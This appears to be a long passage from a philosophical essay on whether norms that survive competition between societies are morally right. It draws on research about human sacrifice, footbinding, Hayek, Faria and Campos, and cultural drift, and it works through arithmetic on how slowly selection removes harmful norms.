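Defenders of premise 3 can reply that cruel norms help societies only for a while. Turchin makes this case about human sacrifice. He agrees that sacrifice may have helped rulers keep the lower orders down, but not that it made their societies more durable. Extreme inequality destroys cooperation between rulers and ruled, so early states were always at risk of rebellion or conquest. He argues that as war pushed societies to become larger, those with less unequal norms replaced the old despotisms.

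Turchin thinks Watts's team could not have detected this because it studied only small societies. Even Hawaii, the most complex of the 93, had chiefdoms of at most about 100,000 people, while the great empires of Europe and Asia had tens of millions. He says that if sacrifice stabilises hierarchy, it should persist as societies grow to that size.

Turchin and others built Seshat, a database of past societies, partly to answer such questions. Neatorama's *Did Human Sacrifice Help People Form Complex Societies* (2018) quotes an article by the journalist Laura Spinney on the Seshat team's then unpublished results. Those results suggested that human sacrifice destabilises societies of more than about 100,000 people. Harvey Whitehouse, an anthropologist on the team, told Spinney that sacrifice disappears from larger societies "because they cannot survive with that level of injustice". This is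 almost exactly premise 3. A later book based on Seshat found a similar pattern in politics. According to Complexity Science Hub's *A New Book with a New Look at Our Deep Past*, societies around the world moved towards egalitarian ideals and limits on rulers as they reached a certain level of complexity.

The threshold of 100,000 people has some large exceptions. Safranski points out that the Aztec empire, with at least five million people, and Carthage, with at least 150,000, still practised human sacrifice when their enemies destroyed them. Rome outlawed it only in the last century of the republic, when it already dominated the Mediterranean.

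A defender could point out that the Aztecs and Carthage fell, but the Aztecs' defeat, like Nazi Germany's, is a poor test of any one norm. Safranski thinks that the Aztecs' need to capture prisoners for sacrifice, when they could have killed them in battle, hampered their defence against the Spanish. The Tlaxcalans, whom the Aztecs had long fought for captives, also joined the Spanish side. But the Tlaxcalans practised human sacrifice too, and the Spanish brought steel, horses and smallpox.

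Sacrifice also outlasted the Inca empire. Spinney, in *Did human sacrifice drive complex societies*, describes a ten-year-old girl who had been walled up in a funerary tower in the Bolivian highlands. A miner found her alive three days later, in 1598, several decades after the empire had fallen. The practice died out because the new Catholic rulers found it morally unacceptable.

Sacrifice could be absent from most large states for several reasons. States that practised it may have fallen before they could grow, as premise 3 predicts. Rulers may instead have abandoned it because a new religion forbade it, or because soldiers and courts could now keep order without it. Conquerors may also have banned it. A database that records only which societies practised sacrifice and how large they were can't distinguish between these explanations.

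The defender would have better evidence if, among states of similar size in the same region and with similar weapons, those that practised sacrifice broke up or lost wars sooner than those that did not. Researchers could then use Price's equation to divide the decline of sacrifice into a part caused by societies failing and a part caused by changes within surviving ones. The defender needs the first part to be large. For hostility to outsiders, the equivalent evidence would be that aggressive states provoke alliances against themselves and lose more from this than they gain by conquest. For footbinding, the first part is close to zero, because the practice disappeared within a generation while the country and most of its families survived.

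## Whether a norm that survives is for that reason right

Human sacrifice and footbinding lasted for centuries, so survival can't prove that a norm is right, but it could still be evidence. Some writers think long-lived norms contain practical wisdom that the people who follow them couldn't put into words. Others go further and hold that the norms that make a society successful are, for that reason, morally true.

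### Hayek's cockroaches

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of this practical wisdom. People inherit rules about property, contracts and honesty without knowing everything these rules do. A merchant may keep his promises only because his father did, yet the habit lets distant strangers trade. Hayek thought such rules had spread because the groups that followed them displaced the groups that didn't. Since nobody designed the rules, he doubted that anybody could safely redesign them all at once. He thought a reformer who changes one rule has to leave most of the others alone and "take for granted much that we do not understand".

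This is a claim about usefulness. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek denied that the surviving traditions are therefore morally good. He wrote that cockroaches have survived too, and that he didn't claim they have moral value. He was answering Bertrand Russell's objection that if evolution were the test of ethics, we could be indifferent to its course, because whatever it produced would count as best.

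Many critics didn't accept the denial. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, collects their complaints that Hayek resembles Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. One sociologist thought Hayek would have to find even Nazism acceptable. Whitman considers this unfair, citing passages where Hayek says that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs and that some of the law that develops case by case may be very bad.

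Whitman also argues from biology that selection could be relied on to produce the best possible result only if it had unlimited time and a stable environment. It has neither, which is why people still have ear muscles they don't need. Even if selection had made a society's norms ideal for survival, Whitman argues, they would meet some other standard only by coincidence.

Denis (2002), in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist*, replied by putting Whitman's quotations from Hayek back in context. Right after the passage about cockroaches, Hayek claims that discarding certain traditions would doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death. He says that evolved rules need critical scrutiny because governments have so often interfered with their evolution. He adds that a free society is in little danger of destroying itself, because groups with impractical ideals would decline and others,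 "less moral by current standards", would replace them. Denis concludes that Hayek considered the process itself benign and blamed its bad results on the state.

Denis seems to be right about what Hayek expected. But the warning about poverty and death is an ordinary moral argument, since it relies on poverty and death being bad, not on the traditions being old. Hayek did have a standard other than survival, but it is close to what selection between societies favours anyway, because a society that keeps more people alive will often outgrow its rivals. Counting how many people are alive also leaves out how some of them are treated.

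Denis also argues that no rule can spread by benefiting the group while harming the individuals who follow it, because selfish people would ignore it and prosper. This objection is weaker, since punishment can leave people who ignore a rule worse off than those who obey it.

The dispute matters in practice because, as Denis points out, someone who thinks a bad rule is a temporary flaw in a benign process will tend to wait, while someone who thinks the process does not favor human welfare will want to reform the rule now. Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, was closer to the second view. He judged laws by their usefulness, whatever their origin, and according to Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, he thought customary law had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often improved it.

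People who judge norms by their success can disagree about which norms succeed. Hayek believed that societies with a market morality would outgrow those with tribal loyalties. Faria (2017), in *Is market liberalism adaptive*, applies the same test but argues that market morality has maladaptive tendencies and that Hayek underestimated the value of tribal goals.

### The claim that adaptive norms are moral truths

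Faria and the philosopher André Santos Campos later defended the position that Hayek said he did not hold. A norm is adaptive if it raises the competitive success of the society holding it, and they measure this success mainly by how well the group reproduces and perpetuates itself. Their argument has five steps.

1. The function of morality is to produce cooperation that helps a group survive and reproduce.
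2. Something is good if it performs its function, so moral rules that help a group survive and reproduce are objectively good.
3. People can discover such rules by reasoning, and don't merely follow fixed instincts.
4. Competition between groups removes groups whose rules are maladaptive.
5. The adaptive rules that remain are therefore likely to be moral truths.

They support the third step by comparing the mind to the immune system. Part of the immune system responds automatically to familiar threats. Another part produces many new antibodies and multiplies the ones that happen to match a new disease. They think the mind has similar parts, so people can invent rules for situations their ancestors never met.

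The truths they have in mind can differ between societies, because different rules suit different circumstances. These truths can also be unwelcome. If favouring one's own group is adaptive and treating all groups equally is not, then universal equality "cannot be true", they write, because groups that practise it will lose to groups that don't.

The second step is the weakest. It is meant to answer the objection that nobody can derive what people ought to do from facts about what helps them reproduce. But "good" in this step means only "effective". A thumbscrew that is good in this sense causes great pain, and that gives nobody a reason to use one. Even if morality evolved because it helped groups to multiply, people may have other aims, as they do when they use contraception. Faria and Campos reply that anyone who rebels against morality's function has left morality. That reply restates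 their definition of morality and gives people who reject the definition no reason to accept it.

### A society that exterminates its neighbour

An obvious objection is that some adaptive conduct is plainly wrong. Other philosophers who connect morality with evolution reply that a true moral rule must be adaptive but that not every adaptive rule is true. Faria and Campos instead argue that atrocities generally aren't adaptive in the long run. Rape may benefit the rapist, but a group with many rapists cooperates badly. Mass rape by a conquering army may create a new people hostile to the conquerors. Genocide destroys groups with which the killers could have had a profitable relationship.

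These points may be correct in many cases, but they depend heavily on the circumstances, as a hypothetical example shows. Two peoples of 50,000 each share a remote valley. If they trade with each other for a century, each grows to 80,000. If the first people exterminates the second, it loses 5,000 members in the fighting and, with nobody to trade with, grows to only 70,000. By this count, trade is better for the first people.

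However, Faria and Campos also write that natural selection depends on relative success, so what matters is that a group keeps outgrowing other groups. By that measure, extermination is better than trade, because trade leaves the first people with half of the valley's population, while extermination gives them the whole valley. If no outside power can punish the killers, the theory implies that they did the right thing.

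Changing the numbers so that trade is more beneficial than extermination wouldn't remove the difficulty. The extermination would then be wrong under the theory, but only because trade would have served the killers better. The deaths of 50,000 people would count only through their effect on the killers' prospects.

Real killers have sometimes escaped such a penalty. Two Māori tribes invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori who lived there. A generation later, in 1870, a New Zealand court awarded the invaders about 97 per cent of the land.

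Faria and Campos concede that acts we consider unacceptable may be adaptive in some circumstances, and call this an uncomfortable possibility. They ask anyone who claims that an atrocity was adaptive to show that no alternative would have served the group better. They also suggest that genocide is probably less adaptive than it looks, because people now usually condemn it. But here they assume that our moral judgements follow what is adaptive, which is the point in dispute.

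### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

A norm can help a society succeed without being right if moral truth concerns something narrower than success. Sterelny and Fraser (2016), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, think it concerns cooperation. On their account, a true moral rule belongs to a set of rules that would bring a group large gains from cooperation and share them fairly enough for almost everyone to keep cooperating. Which rules would do this is a matter of fact, whatever people believe. It depends on the group's size and way of life, so no single set is best for everyone.

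They describe three ways people could come to hold such rules. Someone who shares food sees the other person's pleasure, enjoys it and is more likely to share again. People whose neighbours live by different norms can see whose lives go badly, for instance because of endless feuds. Selection between societies favours groups whose norms keep the peace among their members.

Sterelny and Fraser compare moral beliefs to ancient astronomy, which was badly wrong about the heavens but still helped people navigate and keep calendars because it matched real patterns. If day length had varied differently with the seasons, people would have noticed. Beliefs about witches matched nothing real, and burning the accused never prevented a crop failure. Sterelny and Fraser expect moral beliefs to include both kinds.

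Moral beliefs are also subject to a pressure that mostly did not affect beliefs about the stars. People gain by holding the same norms as their neighbours, even if those norms damage cooperation. Where custom forbids men and women to mix, a man who ignores it seems odd and unpredictable, and others may avoid him. Elites also shape norms to suit themselves. For this reason, Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs may have matched the facts about cooperation better among foragers than in the first states.

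A norm may be old because it supports cooperation, because anyone who drops it first ends up worse off, or because powerful people benefit from it. We can't tell which from its age alone. If Mackie's account of the marriage market is right, footbinding lasted for the second reason.

This view deals with slavery better than the view that adaptive norms are moral truths. A slave society may be strong, but it doesn't give its slaves a fair share of what they produce. The view has more trouble with extermination, because Sterelny and Fraser are mainly concerned with cooperation within a group, and a people that has killed its neighbours no longer needs anything from them. They expect most good sets of rules to forbid cruelty, but suggest that we would feel differently about cruelty if cooperation had been possible only with cruel punishments. Readers who think extermination is wrong even when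 it doesn't damage cooperation among the killers will need a broader standard.

### Whether a match would be a coincidence

The broader the standard, the harder it is to see why selection would favour norms that meet it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street raised a problem of this kind for the view that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone values. Natural selection favoured some basic moral tendencies, such as caring for our children, because people with those tendencies left more descendants. If moral truth had no effect on which tendencies were selected, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to match it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

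Street's opponents can say it was no coincidence that evolution led us towards moral truths, because our ancestors did better when they perceived them. Street thinks a simpler explanation is enough. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring for them was objectively right. Darwin imagined a similar case in *The Descent of Man*, where he wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Presumably they would be as certain of this as we are that it is wrong.

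Street was writing about biologically inherited tendencies, but her argument applies equally well to selection between societies. If the Nuer gained land because of their marriage payments, they would have gained it whether or not those payments were just. Faria and Campos object that morals change much faster than genes, so moral judgement can't simply be an evolved reflex. They may be right, but the speed of moral change doesn't show that it is in the right direction. Clothing fashions also change faster than genes, and nobody takes that as evidence that they are approaching a truth.

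David Enoch, a philosopher who believes in independent moral truths, offered a better reply in 2010. Selection tends to favour behaviour that keeps people alive. If survival is at least somewhat good, then much of what selection favours will also be good, and this won't be a coincidence. His reply makes a moral assumption, but a modest one that most people share. Applied to societies, it gives some reason to expect decent norms about feeding children or keeping the peace at home, but much less reason to expect decent norms about foreigners, or about members whose misery does the society little harm.

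### The spread of liberal values

The history of the last few centuries seems to offer more direct evidence. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that societies around the world have been converging on liberalism, by which he meant recognising people's moral equality, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. They have moved this way on slavery, torture, war, voting and the position of women. The change was too fast for biological evolution to explain, and he thought that explaining each part of it by a separate cultural cause would require large coincidences. He concluded that people had gradually recognised that liberal values are objectively correct.

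Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains the same history without appealing to moral truths. Most people in an unequal society dislike being abused, and they demand better treatment when they have the power to get it, usually for themselves first. The white colonists who declared that all men are created equal went on holding slaves. A slave later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard similar words at a reading of the new Massachusetts constitution in 1780, and she sued for her freedom and won. The men of the French Revolution proclaimed equality and then banned women's political clubs in 1793. Cofnas asks why these men applied equality only to themselves if they had discovered a truth about it.

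The rest of Cofnas's explanation is prosperity and better government. Prosperous people have less reason to rob and fight, and they have less need to defend themselves when the police are effective. As violence becomes rarer, people become more sensitive to it and sympathise more readily with its victims. Huemer had pointed out that Europe's murder rate fell from 35 per 100,000 people in the year 1300 to 3 today, and he attributed this partly to changed values. Cofnas replies that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although nobody thinks Americans approved of murder in 1990.

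Self-interest also helps to explain why the convergence has been weakest on aid to foreigners, who have little power to demand more. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 per cent thought it spent too little, although aid took less than 1 per cent of the federal budget.

Growing concern for animals is harder to explain this way, because animals can't demand anything. Cofnas can attribute it to empathy, which he thinks evolved because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and exchange favours. But that origin doesn't settle whether empathy misleads us. Eyesight also evolved because it was useful, and it still shows us what is there. The philosopher Colin Marshall, whom Cofnas cites, argues that empathy is likewise a way of detecting moral truth.

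Even if Huemer is right, his explanation gives little support to the idea that a norm's survival shows it is right. He holds that people gave up torture and slavery because they saw that these were wrong, which is deliberate reform rather than selection among norms. Also, for thousands of years, unequal and warlike farming societies displaced more equal foragers. Someone judging norms by their success two thousand years ago would have found strong evidence in favour of kings, slavery and conquest.

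Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of Cofnas's history but thinks it supports one kind of moral truth. If moral truths are truths about what serves people's own long-term aims, then people who pursue their interests can discover them. The oppressed are better off free, and their oppressors also gain in the long run by freeing them, since oppressed people tend to revolt. Arvan adds an argument from the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that rational people need one another's cooperation and can expect others to agree only to fair terms. Theories like this predict that societies will become more liberal and how this will happen, so historians can test them.

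But Cofnas expects the same trend for much the same reasons, while denying that it has anything to do with moral truth. Arvan compares his theory to the theory of gravity, which gains support from each successful prediction. A successful prediction doesn't favour a theory over a rival that made the same prediction, though, so the trend can't show whether Arvan or Cofnas is right. The case for equating morality with long-term interest therefore has to come from philosophical argument.

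Arvan also admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to them. Extermination is an even harder case, because victims who have been killed cannot revolt.

### What "right" has to mean

The argument that survival shows a norm to be right is circular if "right" simply means "adaptive". Someone who wonders whether slavery is wrong would learn only whether slave societies prospered, and could accept every fact about that and still sensibly ask the original question. Cato Unbound's *The Light "Between the Lines" Is Doing All the Work* (2009) raises a related worry about Hayek. If values come from the evolved system itself, moral truth depends on history, and different norms would have been right if a different system had won.

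If "right" means something else, such as giving fair weight to everyone's interests, the argument is no longer circular, but it needs evidence that survival and rightness are linked. Historians could list old norms that nearly everyone now considers right or wrong, and count how many of each lasted five hundred years. Suppose the right ones were 1.5 times as likely to last. If a good argument had left some other norm with only a 20 per cent chance of being right, learning that it had lasted five hundred years would raise that chance to about 27 per cent, so the norm would still probably be wrong.

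A study of whether surviving norms tend to be right would have a serious bias, because the people judging the norms learned much of their morality in societies that survived. If other societies had won, their descendants might have judged the norms differently and still concluded that the surviving ones were right. Survival and rightness could therefore appear correlated even if a norm's rightness had no effect on whether it survived.

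Historians could reduce this bias by looking at how the people subject to a norm responded to it. Slaves ran away even in societies that taught them slavery was just. But this evidence is harder to interpret when the victims enforce the norm themselves, as Chinese mothers with bound feet did when they bound their daughters' feet.

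## How long selection between societies takes

A bad norm can do most of its damage before competition between societies eliminates it. According to premise 4, competition works fast enough, and across enough separate societies, to prevent this. Whether it does depends on how often societies fail and how many of those failures the norm causes.

### Clan wars in New Guinea

Some of the best evidence on how often small societies fail comes from New Guinea, where anthropologists recorded the wars that farming clans had fought with their neighbours. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used these records to calculate what share of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation among several peoples, including the Mae Enga, the Maring and the Mendi. For the Mae Enga it was 18 per cent, according to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*.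 Across all the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite a lower figure of 10 per cent from the same study.

A clan typically disappeared because it lost a war and most of its members fled to relatives in other clans. From the rates at which clans disappeared, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a trait that helps groups compete would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Selection could work this fast if the trait decided which clans lost. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which norms the wars favoured, so the records don't show any particular norm spreading.

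Turchin points out that clans are also the wrong size of group for many questions. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, so whole peoples rarely replaced one another there, even though clans often did. The intense fighting was between clans of the same people. These clans presumably shared most of their customs, and a war between two clans can't remove a marriage rule that both follow. Selection among norms that a whole people shares must have been far slower in New Guinea than the clan figures suggest.

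Turchin attributes this to mountains and thick forest, which kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, one people could drive out another across thousands of kilometres. Even there, he describes only three great expansions in about three thousand years, first by speakers of Iranian languages, then by Turkic and Mongolic nomads, and finally by Russians.

### The arithmetic of a slow decline

A simple formula describes how a norm declines when the societies that hold it fail more often than others. Let p be the share of societies that hold the norm, so that the odds of finding it in a randomly chosen society are p/(1 − p). If the norm's disadvantage per generation is s, then after t generations

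odds after t generations = starting odds × e^(−st)

where e is about 2.718. When s is 0.05, a society with the norm is about 95 per cent as likely to last through a generation as a society without it. The formula assumes that offshoots of the surviving societies fill the empty places and keep their founders' norms.

Suppose the share of societies that hold a norm falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. The odds that a society holds it then fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the fall takes about 4.39/s generations. That is about 88 generations (2,200 years) at s = 0.05 and about 22 generations (550 years) at s = 0.2.

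The New Guinea rates give similar times. If clans with a bad norm fail at the median rate of 16.7 per cent per generation and clans without it never fail, the share of clans with the norm falls from 90 to 10 per cent in about 600 years. At the lower rate of 10 per cent, this takes about 1,040 years. But clans also lose wars because they are small, unlucky or short of allies. If 18 per cent of clans with the norm fail in each generation, compared with 15 per cent of the others, the fall takes about 3,000 years.

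A norm that nearly every society holds is even harder to remove, because there are few societies with a better norm to replace those that fail. At s = 0.05, a norm held by 99 per cent of societies takes about 1,200 years to fall to 90 per cent.

The formula also works in reverse, as a rough test of whether the failure of societies could explain a change that historians have observed. In 1780 slavery or serfdom was legal in most of the world. Suppose, as a guess, that the share of countries permitting it fell from 90 to 10 per cent over the next 150 years, or six generations. If the failure of societies alone had caused this, s would have been about 0.73, and countries with slavery would have been only about half as likely as the others to survive each generation. Countries with slavery didn't fail at that rate. Britain, France, Spain and Brazil all abolished it and survived. Reform, imitation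 and foreign pressure must account for most of the change.

Conquest can work quickly. The Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory within the nineteenth century, or about four generations, which implies an advantage of around 0.35 per generation. At that pace, a norm would fall from 90 to 10 per cent in a little over 300 years. But the Nuer are famous among anthropologists partly because they expanded so fast.

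### Chance, mixed learning and the return of bad norms

The formula describes the average outcome across many societies. When there are few societies, luck matters a great deal, especially for a better norm that is just starting out. In the example with failure rates of 18 and 15 per cent, suppose that only one clan has the better norm and that surviving clans split to fill the empty places. The better norm would then die out about four times in five, because a single clan can easily lose a war even with a good norm. It would have to arise several times before it had a reasonable chance of spreading.

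Frequent failure of societies also reduces the variety that selection needs. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulates customs that neither help nor harm the groups that have them. When local groups died out often, there were fewer different customs and new ones accumulated more slowly. So if societies constantly destroy one another, bad norms may disappear faster, but promising alternatives may also disappear before anyone can find out that they are better.

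Bad norms can also return. Suppose that s is 0.05 and that in each generation 1 per cent of the societies without the norm adopt it, perhaps because a new ruler finds it useful. The norm's share stops falling when new adoptions balance the losses, which happens at 0.01/0.05, or 20 per cent of societies, so it never falls to 10 per cent. A cruelty that profits whoever controls a society is likely to keep returning in this way, as slavery did in the French colonies in 1802.

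The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a more basic objection, which *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises. People learn from many members of their community and from their own experience, so a custom often has no single "parent". The formula requires something like descent between societies, because a new society has to take its norms from surviving societies. If refugees from a failed society help raise the next generation elsewhere, some of their norms continue, so the failure removes less than the formula implies. Like Gwern's doubts about copying, this objection is weaker for norms that people enforce.

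### Copying a better-off neighbour

A society can change its norms without first failing if its members copy a more successful society. Boyd and Richerson (2002) modelled this process in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*. Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, explains it with their example of drinking. Some people drink too much because they care little about the long-term consequences. In a puritanical village, disapproval makes drinking less attractive, so people drink less and are better off overall. In a tolerant village, they drink more. Puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, so whoever is in the minority has an unpleasant time.

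Suppose, with made-up numbers, that everyone in a tolerant village has a welfare of 100 and everyone in a puritanical village has 150. A lone puritan in the tolerant village has only 95, because his neighbours find him tiresome. If the two villages never met, the tolerant one would stay tolerant, even though everyone in it would be better off if they all changed together.

Now suppose that villagers sometimes compare themselves with people from the next village, and that they are more likely to copy someone the better off that person is. A tolerant villager who meets a puritan from the other village sees that the puritan is better off by 50, while tolerant people at home are better off than puritans by only 5. If enough villagers copy their neighbours, puritans become the majority, and tolerant people are then the ones who deviate from the norm. The village can then influence the one beyond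 it. The speed of this process depends on how often people imitate each other, which can be many times in a generation, rather than on how often villages collapse.

This fast route requires both norms to be stable once they are common. Otherwise the village that starts with the better norm would lose it before anyone copied it. People must also learn mostly from a few neighbouring groups. If they learned equally from every group, they would hardly ever meet someone from the one village with the better norm, and the norm would never gain a majority anywhere else.

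Imitation must also be strong enough, relative to contact with outsiders, to keep the groups different. Boyd and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 500 groups of 100 people. Half the groups started with one norm and half with the other, and people compared themselves with someone from another group 2 per cent of the time. When people were only slightly inclined to copy those doing better, the share of variation that lay between groups soon fell from 1 to about 0.2. When they were strongly inclined to, it settled at about 0.8. Neither norm had an overall advantage in the simulation, so it shows only that differences can last long enough for selection to act on them.

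People also can't copy practices they can't see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of lobster fishing groups, which can see the antennas on a successful neighbouring group's boats and install radios too. They can't see an effective bookkeeping system from the water, so it might spread only if the groups without it failed. Many moral norms are more like the bookkeeping, because visitors can see that a country is rich but not whether its fair treatment of orphans contributes to its wealth.

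Collins objects to calling this process group selection, since the norm spreads inside each new group because it benefits the individuals who adopt it. That benefit matters for premise 4, because copying removes a norm quickly when the people who can copy would be better off without it. In the drinking example, the people who change their norm are also the ones who benefit. But *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares social learning to contagion and notes that traits can spread like a virus, regardless of their hosts' well-being. Copying can be just as quick when it harms people who have no say. Jamaica, for example, adopted much of the Barbados slave code within three years.

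### How long states and norms last

The beginning and end of a state are easier to date than those of a clan. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman examined 41 empires from more than three thousand years of history and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. An old empire was no more likely to end in the next year than a young one. An empire therefore had about an 11 per cent chance of ending in any 25-year period, close to the lower estimate for New Guinea clans. Even if one bad norm caused all these endings and empires without it lasted for ever, the norm would take about 970 years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of empires.

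Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), including Luke Kemp, reached a different conclusion about age in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that growing inequality, extractive institutions, environmental damage and increasing complexity may be the reasons. If inequality is the main reason, the finding gives some support to premise 3. But a norm that a state has held since its foundation can explain a rising risk only if the norm's damage builds up, as it might when an elite takes a little more land in each generation.

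The end of a state is also a poor measure of how long its norms last. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) give an example in *Persecution Perpetuated*. When the Black Death reached Germany in the mid-fourteenth century, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them, while other towns with Jewish communities had no such massacre. In the 1920s, nearly six hundred years later, violence against Jews was more likely in the towns that had attacked them during the plague. Those towns also gave the Nazi party more votes and deported more of their Jewish residents after 1933. By then, both the Holy Roman Empire and the German Empire that Bismarck founded had ended.

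Many of these towns had expelled their Jews in the late Middle Ages, so hostility seems to have persisted for generations in places where few or no Jews lived. Morgan Kelly warned in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that studies like this one, which link the distant past to the present, often overstate their evidence because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways. Still, Voigtländer and Voth compared several signs of antisemitism and got generally consistent results.

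They also found that the link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. This fits the idea that contact with outsiders can weaken a norm, but it could also mean that newcomers replaced the old population, or that merchants had a financial reason to tolerate people they did business with. Either way, a hatred that harmed its holders only slightly could survive for centuries where outsiders rarely came.

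### Why fast change is not fast correction

Defenders of premise 4 can point out that culture changes quickly. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), Charles Perreault compared changes in human technologies in the archaeological record with changes in the bodies of animals. Change looks faster over short periods than over long ones, because pots that become wider in one century may become narrower in the next. Perreault found that culture changes faster than biology even after he allowed for this and for how long each species takes to reproduce.

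This is good evidence that people can adapt faster than natural selection on genes would allow. But Perreault measured how fast objects changed, and moral norms can change more slowly. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* uses family trees of languages, much as Watts's team did for human sacrifice, to estimate how often customs changed. For 48 traits in the Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European language families, the median rate was 2.9 changes per 10,000 years, or one in about 3,400 years. Among the Tupi peoples, warfare, shamanism and beliefs about paternity changed only about once in 10,000 years.

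Some customs changed much faster than this. In the Austronesian family, peoples who expected a husband to live with his wife's family switched to expecting her to live with his at an estimated rate of about 20 times per 10,000 years, or once in roughly 500 years. The method also uses broad categories, so a people could reform many of its marriage rules without the researchers counting any change. Even so, these figures make it hard to assume that major institutions change quickly just because pottery does.

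When social norms change faster than other customs, selection on them may be weak. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* compares Bantu and Austronesian societies and finds that customs closely linked to the natural environment change more slowly than social and political ones. The likely reason is similar to Gwern's point that mistakes in farming soon show. A poor inheritance law, by contrast, may do no obvious damage for generations, so people are freer to change it, for better or worse.

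Rapid changes in norms can prevent selection from working. Suppose societies with a certain norm fail slightly more often than others, so that selection would take 88 generations to make the norm rare. If societies typically adopt or drop the norm every ten generations for unrelated reasons, a society that fails may have held it for only part of its history, and its successor may soon adopt it again. In *Cultural Network Structure*, the economist Robin Hanson lists slow enough change within cultures as one of his conditions for healthy cultural evolution.

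### The people who live under the norm meanwhile

Premise 4 is about harm as well as time, and the same formula can be used to estimate the harm. If all societies are the same size and their population stays constant, a norm that falls from 90 to 10 per cent at s = 0.05 does as much harm during that fall as it would if every society held it for 44 generations. If each generation has 10 million people and the norm ruins the lives of one in twenty of those subject to it, it ruins about 22 million lives in that time. At s = 0.2, the total is still about 5.5 million.

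Most of this harm comes early, when the norm is still common. A norm with a 90 per cent share does about 70 per cent of its remaining harm before that share falls to 50 per cent, whatever the value of s. A norm that starts at 99 per cent does an even larger part of its harm before falling to 50 per cent. So if selection works only by making societies with the norm fail, it can't satisfy premise 4 for a norm that is already widespread. It could satisfy the premise for a norm that few societies have adopted, or if imitation removes the norm much faster.

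Selection through war is also itself harmful. Turchin cites one anthropologist's estimate that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes.

Footbinding was an established custom for about 25 generations. Even in Tinghsien, where it ended quickly, nearly every girl born before the change had her feet bound.

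## Whether selection on norms has weakened in the modern world

Bad norms disappear slowly even where many small societies compete and often fail. Robin Hanson thinks the modern world has few such societies left, so selection now largely fails to limit changes in its norms. He calls this cultural drift. Biologists use "drift" for random change, but Hanson means any change in norms that selection no longer limits, including steady change in one direction.

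### Hanson's argument

In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson compares a culture to a car on a winding road. The driver stays on the road only if he can see and steer well enough for the speed and the bends. Similarly, a culture stays adaptive only if it has enough variety and selection for the pace at which its circumstances and norms change.

He thinks this was generally true three hundred years ago. The world's population doubled only about once every thousand years, so circumstances changed slowly. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely separate and reluctant to change, and they often faced war, famine and disease. If one went wrong, its neighbours quickly replaced it.

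Selection probably did not remove bad norms quickly. At the rate New Guinea clans disappeared, removing a common bad norm would have taken at least centuries. Nobody counted peasant cultures in 1700, and any count would depend on how different two villages must be to count as separate cultures.

The loss of variety that followed is easier to document. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire reported to France's revolutionary government that at least six million of its citizens, about a fifth of the population, knew no French. The historian Eugen Weber described in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) how roads, schools and military service brought a national culture to the countryside, mostly between 1870 and 1914. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay on Hanson's argument, quotes a professor of Catalan philology who laments that many French grandparents and grandchildren have different languages.

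Hanson believes that a few hundred national cultures replaced the peasant ones and have since merged into a single culture, which the world's elites share and other people copy. Because of health, wealth and peace, "cultures hardly ever die anymore". Circumstances also change much faster, since the world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. He thinks norms change faster too, because people admire activists who campaign for big changes, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the society will last.

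Hanson argues in *Culture-Oriented History* that unchecked, more or less random change will usually make a well-adapted culture worse, because highly adaptive cultures are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Suppose a society has 100 norms, each with two possible versions, and holds the adaptive version of 90. If one norm switches at random, there is a 90% chance that the society loses an adaptive version. After 50 random switches, about 65 of the norms will be adaptive, on average.

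By the same arithmetic, if a society holds the morally right version of only 30 norms out of 100, random switches will improve it on average, to about 43 after 50 switches. So random drift makes a society morally worse only if most of its norms were right to begin with. The norms of 1700 included rules against murder and theft that nearly everyone still accepts, but also slavery, serfdom, judicial torture and footbinding.

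### Why technology still improves

In *i fear maladaptive culture* (2024), Hanson describes four things that can keep cultural change adaptive. He doesn't think all of culture has become maladaptive, and worries mainly about norms that lack all four.

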